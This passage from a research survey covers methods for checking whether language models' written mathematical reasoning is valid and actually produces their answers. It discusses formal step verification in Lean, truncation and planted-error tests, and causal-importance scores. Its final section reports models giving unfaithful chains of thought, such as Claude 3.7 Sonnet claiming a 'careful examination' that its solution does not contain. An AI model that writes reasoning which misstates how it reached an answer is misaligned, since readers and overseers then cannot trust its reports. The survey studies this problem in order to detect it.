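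*ProofFlow* (2025) addresses a similar shortcut. If a prover can use everything that came before a step, it may derive the step directly from the problem and bypass the argument in the text. ProofFlow therefore uses a dependency graph to give the prover only the premises that the original step used. This restriction would not expose the gap before 17, because the only premise needed there is the condition in the problem. Limiting the length of the prover's proofs would expose more gaps of this kind but also leave more sound steps unproved.

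*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) rates formal proofs from 0 to 5 on how closely they follow the structure of Euclid's originals. A proof scores 0 if its steps depend on one another in a fundamentally different way from the original, and 5 if it matches the original closely, including the order of constructions and the use of intermediate facts.

### Systems that check solutions step by step

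Early systems left most sound solutions unverified. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) translated solutions one sentence at a time for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The researchers used the correct solutions supplied with the grade-school dataset GSM8K, so a perfect checker would have verified all of them. With a small language model as translator, their system fully verified 6.1% on the first attempt and 27.9% with up to ten attempts at each failed step. On 100 number theory problems from MATH, it verified 6% of the solutions, or 12% after the researchers reworded them by hand to suit the checker.

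Safe has a better translator, GPT-4o, and a prover trained on Lean. Liu and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 MATH problems. It produced well-formed Lean statements for 30,809 of 43,652 steps, or 71% (the paper reports 72.2%). Some of the other steps needed no check. GPT-4o-mini judged 81% of the translations to be good matches for the original steps. The prover proved 81% of the well-formed statements. It could try up to 16 times per step and needed about seven attempts on average.

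Because little can be concluded from a failed proof, Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn the sequence of proof outcomes into a score for the whole solution. They combined this score with one from a process reward model to choose among five solutions to each problem. On MATH, the solutions chosen from Llama 3.1 had the correct answer 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% using the reward model alone and 59.6% using it with a second reward model instead of Lean. These figures measure only final answers, so they do not show whether Safe can detect flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

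*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) checks steps without a full proof assistant. GPT-5 wrote each step as a typed operation, such as adding two numbers with the same unit. A program then checked the operations and looked for a path from the given numbers to the answer. On 199 GSM8K problems, 87.2% of the accepted attempts had correct answers, compared with 40.9% of the rejected ones. The looser of the two acceptance rules required only 30% of the operations to be valid, so an accepted attempt could still contain many invalid steps.

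*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates steps into logic for Z3 and has a language model write out unstated premises. In tests on logic puzzles, law and biomedicine, between 15% and 45% of solutions passed. Their example shows how contradicted steps differ from unsupported ones. Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023. The claim that he is "at most 15" is unsupported but not contradicted, because someone who is at most 18 could be 15 or younger. Feng and colleagues say the system would report the claim as a contradiction.

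FaithSieve does the most to find the first error. It splits each proof into about 16 small steps, has a language model rate how suspicious each one is, and selects about a third of them as candidates for formal checking. It then combines the formal results with the model's own comments. Removing parts of the system changes its accuracy as follows:

| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Correct verdict and location |
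|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Small steps, but no SymPy or Lean | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3% |
| Filter on translations loosened | 70.9% |
| SymPy and Lean, but no small steps | 60.9% |

GPT-5.4 judging alone and the full FaithSieve system each missed 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. Of the 153 sound proofs, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 33 and FaithSieve 14. Formal checks seem to have been most useful for confirming sound steps that GPT-5.4 had marked as doubtful.

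FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per proof, while GPT-5.4 alone used about 900. To test whether extra computation explained the gain, Wang and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, repeatedly judge 200 other reasoning tasks with a similar token budget. A majority vote over 241 judgements scored 51%, compared with 61% for FaithSieve using the same model. GPT-4o, a fairly old model, wrote the proofs in the main test, so the results may not carry over to subtler errors by newer models.

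False alarms are still common in newer systems. *LeanSide* (2026) reports on 137 proofs from user studies. Of the 56 that experts considered fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

### Geometry and combinatorics

Steps in algebra and number theory translate best because they are often equations or inequalities that Mathlib can express directly. FaithSieve's olympiad set contains only these two subjects. In Safe's data, under 3% of the translated steps were geometry, and the prover succeeded on 72% of those, compared with about 82% in algebra and number theory.

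A contest solver can see from a diagram that a point lies between two others, but a formal statement has to include this as a premise. *LeanGeo* (2025) introduces a separate Lean framework for competition geometry, with 122 problems, 43 of which have verified solutions. *MechGeo* (2026) extends this kind of work to translating and proving 200 problems. Some geometry requires new definitions first. *Lean-GAP* (2026) gives the example of constructing a regular 17-gon, which would require formalising the use of a straightedge and compass.

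Coordinates make geometry easier to check, but a checker may then reject valid steps. With step 14 of the heptagon solution as a premise, a prover could refute step 31 because the two steps give different lengths for AC. It would also refute step 31 if the solver had deliberately changed the triangle's shape in a way that preserved the area ratios.

*CombiBench* (2025) attributes the difficulty of formalizing combinatorics partly to Mathlib's lack of material on the subject, which forces translators to define many concepts themselves. More than a quarter of the benchmark's formal problem statements are over 20 lines long, and the longest has 67 lines. Safe's prover nevertheless succeeded on 81% of combinatorics steps. Many of these steps may have been calculations, such as C(10, 3) = 120. Proving such a calculation doesn't show that C(10, 3) counts the right objects, which is harder to check.

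### Proving the answer afresh

Some systems ignore the model's steps and use Lean to try to prove the final answer. FANS, described in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026), turns the problem and each candidate answer into a theorem, then chooses among the answers it can prove. The paper's own method saves work by translating the problem once and changing only the answer for each candidate. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a similar proof check to train models without an answer key.

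A proof of this kind certifies the answer but does not check the original chain of thought. Lean could prove that 16/64 is 1/4, or that the counting problem with seven empty headings has the answer 245, whatever the model wrote. This method can therefore replace the answer key, but it cannot identify false positives or replace the person who reads the solution.

Asking the model to write a Lean proof after its own solution does not verify the solution's reasoning either. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that, on logic problems, few of these proofs compiled, and those that did were usually a single command that barely resembled the model's reasoning.

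By late 2026, AI could produce machine-checked proofs far beyond competition level. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function and the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after checking that the formal statement matches the conjecture, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in the kernel.

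The first of these checks involves the same translation problem, but experts had to examine only one statement, which was already in Mathlib. Checking a 30-step contest solution can require 30 new statements, each with its own premises, and a language model usually writes them all.

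## Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

A model may write a flawless solution without using it to reach the answer, and checks on validity or closure cannot detect this. Some researchers test for it by changing the problem so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. Others change the chain of thought, which should change the answer if the answer depends on it.

The results are often ambiguous. If a model still gets the right answer after someone plants an error in its reasoning, it may have caught the error, or it may never have relied on the written steps.

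### New versions of known problems

In *DEDUCE* (2025), Pandey, Dubey and colleagues measure what they call deductive consistency. They give a model a new version of a familiar problem, along with the first k steps of a correct solution, and check whether it derives the conclusion that comes l steps later. The score is

consistency(k, l) = problems where the model derives that conclusion / all problems.

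In a version of the problem about Jo's book with new numbers, Jo is on page 100 of 250 and was on page 50 an hour ago. The correct conclusions are that 150 pages remain, that the pace is 50 pages an hour, and that Jo needs 3 more hours. If the researchers supply the first conclusion, the pace is one step away and the time is two steps away.

If the score falls as k grows and l stays the same, the model has trouble using a longer list of premises. If the score falls as l grows, the model has trouble with inference. Changing k without fixing l would confuse these two problems, because each supplied step also leaves the model less to do.

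The researchers started with 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Llama-3-70B turned each solution into two versions, a template with blanks for the numbers and a Python program. If the two agreed at every step, the program could calculate the correct intermediate values for any new numbers. The final set had 165 problems.

On the original problems, every model scored 100% at every distance. On the new versions, scores fell by 15% to 30% as the distance grew from one step to five, while the number of supplied premises made little difference. In this table, decay is the fall of a straight line fitted across the whole range of distances:

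| Model | Score one step ahead | Decay in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 91% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 92% | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 84% | 25 |

Small differences between models mean little, since the paper gives the decay of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as 12 points in one table and 6 in another.

Pandey and colleagues attribute the perfect scores on the original problems to memorisation. Selection probably contributed, because they kept only problems on which every model's original response had passed their filters. Some new versions are also strange. In one, a week has 97 days, and a model that defaults to seven has misread a premise.

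The decay could occur even if later inferences are no harder than earlier ones. If a model makes an error at 4% to 9% of steps and each error carries forward, its score will fall by 15% to 30% over four further steps. The researchers reject early errors as an explanation because models usually get the first step right, but they also found that calculation errors often spread to later steps.

The results only partly carry over to competition problems. Changing the numbers leaves most grade-school problems about equally hard, but contest problems often depend on the original numbers. In the heptagon problem, moving one point can invalidate the simple area argument. The scoring also counts only the intermediate values in one reference solution, so a model that takes another valid route loses credit. The GSM8K problems allowed at most seven supplied premises, far fewer than a long contest solution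 would need, but on longer artificial problems, accuracy fell as the researchers supplied more premises.

A model that does well on new versions of a problem cannot be relying on the old answer. But it could still work out the new answer internally and write the steps afterwards, so researchers also edit the steps themselves.

### Cutting the chain short and planting mistakes

Two widely used tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. In the first, they cut a chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer after two sentences is the same as the answer after six, the last four did not change it. In the second, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, deleted everything after it, and had the original model continue from there.

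One problem says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the multiple-choice options, so the model chose 4.67%, which they describe as the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The model's answer evidently depended on the edited sentence.

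They ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions of the cut or mistake:

| Questions | Cut | Mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
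| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain mattered most for algebra and least for science questions that the model could answer without it. If this pattern holds, chains should matter more in competition mathematics than in easy arithmetic. However, the LogiQA results show that a chain can change many answers without improving accuracy. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains for most of the tasks.

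An unchanged answer after a planted mistake is weak evidence that the model did not use its chain. At least 80% of the planted mistakes were plausible, but some of the others may have done no damage. Chains also repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that editing an important step often had little effect, and attributes this to the model recovering the same information from other steps.

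### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the cutting test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the thinking text after each token and record the probability that the model would then give its eventual answer. If p_k is this probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

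CIR = average of JS(p_k, p_T) over k = 1, …, T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. JS is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1.

Suppose the probability is 5% for the first half of the chain and 95% for the second half. Each cut in the first half contributes about 0.71 and each cut in the second half contributes 0, so CIR is about 0.36. If the probability is 95% from the start, CIR is 0.

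CIR also depends on how much the model writes after finding the answer. If the probability rises from 5% to 95% a tenth of the way through and the model spends the rest of the chain checking, CIR is only 0.07, even though the first tenth was decisive. A low score therefore shows that the model wrote most of the text after settling on an answer, but some of the earlier text may still have been essential.

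Their other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain alone. A program deletes the stated answer, and GPT-4o-mini then predicts it twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise.

A match does not mean that the reasoning is valid. In the example of the rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and a side of 4, the bogus solution adds the two numbers. Without the question, a verifier would add them and get 24. With the question, it could calculate the area correctly and also get 24, so SR would be 1.

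Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. To test whether the model needed its chains, they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with a chain. On the others, training with a chain raised accuracy by an average of 18 points over direct answering.

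This is compatible with the finding by Wen and colleagues that answer rewards encourage sound reasoning on AIME, because a chain of thought can be sound even if the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. The tasks also differ. A small model may learn to rotate a matrix without writing out the steps, but it is much less likely to solve an AIME problem that way.

Training on worked explanations raised both CIR and SR. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores were near zero and fine-tuned the model on up to 512 explanations written by o3-mini before the reinforcement learning. CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.75 instead of below 0.1. Adding either score to the reward also raised both without reducing accuracy.

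### Copying the stated answer

Many experiments change one part of a finished chain of reasoning and leave the rest unchanged, including the line that states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that these experiments mostly measure whether the model copies that line.

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B the benchmark's own solutions to GSM8K problems and planted errors in the first, middle or last third. Errors in the first two thirds had no effect, but errors in the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%. Most of that drop probably occurred because the last third contained the stated answer, which the edits could change. After Garcia removed the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

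Another experiment combined correct or wrong steps with a correct or wrong answer line. The table gives the share of correct final answers:

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 99% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line had far more influence than the steps, but the steps still had some effect. When the answer line was wrong, both models did much better if the steps were correct.

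The copying largely disappeared in the biggest model, Qwen2.5-32B, which still gave the right answer 94% of the time when the steps were correct but the answer line was wrong. It got only 30% right from the question alone, so it must have used the steps in most cases. Garcia also repeated the first experiment on MATH problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Errors in the last third cut its accuracy from 69% to 6% with the answer line present, but only from 54% to 51% without it. When the answer line was removed, errors in the middle third did the most damage, cutting accuracy to 39%.

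All these models were reading solutions that someone else had written. When Garcia tested models as they generated their own chains, the models settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model can therefore work through its steps while writing and still copy the stated answer when it reads the text back.

The objection matters less for the test in which Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake, because they deleted everything after the mistake and left no old answer to copy. It matters more for their cutting test, where the first cut can remove the sentence that states the answer, and for CIR, where p_T may be high only because the chain ends by stating the answer.

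As controls, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy from the question alone, recording where the answer appears in the chain, and planting errors at every position. If a model can solve the problem without the chain, its resistance to errors in the chain shows very little about whether its answer depends on the steps.

### Recovery from planted errors

Recent reasoning models recover from most planted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of thought of nine models on 600 olympiad problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, made one of seven changes and had the model continue from there eight times. The changes included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and text from Wikipedia. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations almost always reached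 the right answer.

In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The number is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12. When the researchers inserted a false claim about multiplying by 9, the model replied, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." However, their example of a wrong step for this problem restates the condition correctly. If other supposedly wrong steps were also harmless, the results for that test overstate how well the model recovers from errors.

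Models expressed doubt more often after most of the edits, but less often after paraphrasing. About 15% of sentences in unedited chains expressed doubt, compared with about 8% of the sentences that followed when the researchers paraphrased the chain so far. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, though the mathematics was the same. Doubt shows that a model noticed something, but it may have noticed only a change of style. One model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step by another model, then decided that the step was fine.

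Recovery was much rarer in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), by Amjith, Dusad and colleagues. They tested versions of Qwen3-4B on 100 MATH problems, first normally and then with a flawed first step already written. One such step gives each angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n.

| Training | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a flawed first step |
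|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| The same with calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| The same with reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| The same with both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

The researchers describe 24% as substantially better than 19%, but each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. They acknowledge that the overlap between these ranges prevents strong conclusions. Their model also failed most of the problems even without a planted error, whereas von Recum and colleagues used only problems their models could solve.

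The second row shows why these results are hard to interpret. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a flawed first step lowered the model's score by 22 points, compared with 11 before training. Amjith and colleagues treat failure to recover from the error as a weakness, but in a test of causal importance, the same drop would count as evidence that the model depends more on its chain of thought.

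*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes an alternative to planting errors. The method cuts off a model's own wrong solution after the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer from each point.

### Telling checking from ignoring

A model that explicitly corrects an error has evidently processed the text containing it. Silent recoveries, in which the error stays in the chain but the final answer is correct, are harder to interpret. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems with planted errors and 41% to 59% of MATH problems. They openly corrected the error in under 6% of the grade-school cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered by openly backtracking in 82%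 of the MATH cases.

One way to investigate silent recovery is to vary how easy the error is to notice. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in solutions to word problems and sorted the recoveries by hand. All three models they tested recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. A model that ignored its text completely would recover equally often in both cases.

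Yee and colleagues also varied the position of the error in tests of GPT-4. The model recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the solution repeated the wrong number. Open corrections followed this pattern closely, but silent recoveries depended much less on the error's position. They conclude that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms. Some silent recoveries could still come from a model whose answers depend little on its chain of thought.

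A more direct test would put a necessary fact only in the chain. Suppose the problem gives a rectangle's perimeter as 20 and asks for its area, and the first line of the chain reports that one side measures 4. The researcher then plants an error by writing that the other side is 5 instead of 6. In a second version, the reported side is 3 and the planted value for the other side is 6 instead of 7. The model's two answers would show how it used the text:

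| What the model does | Answer when the side is 4 | Answer when the side is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the chain and corrects the error | 24 | 21 |
| Reads the chain and accepts the error | 20 | 18 |
| Ignores the chain | can only guess | can only guess |

A model could still read the measurement, skip the planted step and solve the rest again. To distinguish this from checking, the test should plant an error that is easy to check but slow to correct, such as a false root of a complicated equation. A model that checks could then report that the root fails, even with too few tokens left to find the right one. All versions should have the same token limit. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly argues that a strong test changes the content of a step while holding the amount of computation fixed.

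*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a related procedure for tasks that a program can solve. The researchers change one intermediate value in the model's chain, and the program recalculates the answer that should follow. They also make a harmless edit that should leave the answer unchanged. Using both edits helps distinguish a model that follows the content of its chain from one whose answer would change after any edit. They include chains that originally led to wrong answers, since keeping only the successful ones could bias the result.

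### Unacknowledged shortcuts on Putnam problems

Edited chains are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues studied unedited solutions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They looked for signs that the stated argument could not have produced the answer. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and left out those with easily guessed answers. Six models wrote solutions, and the researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers.

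A judge model first identified the steps that the stated argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of these, including whether the step was clearly illogical and whether the solution admitted this. The researchers read every solution the judge flagged.

One problem is to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking phase, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For larger n, it tried n = 2 with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which fails. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every other case, but its solution contains no such examination.

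A valid proof is short. For n = 2, the remainders on division by 3 show that a, b and c are all multiples of 3. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution, and repeating this step would give smaller and smaller solutions forever, which is impossible for positive integers. For n of 3 or more, the same argument works with 2 in place of 3.

For all three developers, the model with a thinking phase took such shortcuts in a smaller share of its correct solutions than the model without one. The gap averaged about 17 percentage points, or 19 with a newer judge. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all the shortcuts, because shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The researchers confirmed shortcuts in 14 of the 17 solutions flagged there. When models retried problems with confirmed shortcuts, they took one 65% of the time, compared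 with a baseline of about 19%.

These cases show that the written argument does not justify the answer, but not where the answer came from. Claude may have guessed from the one failed trial. If so, the trial did influence the answer, and only the claim of a careful examination was false. Claude may also have recalled a similar problem. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the strongest models, when asked separately, recognised their own steps as illogical. This shows that the models could detect the error later, but it is weaker evidence that they were aware of it while writing.
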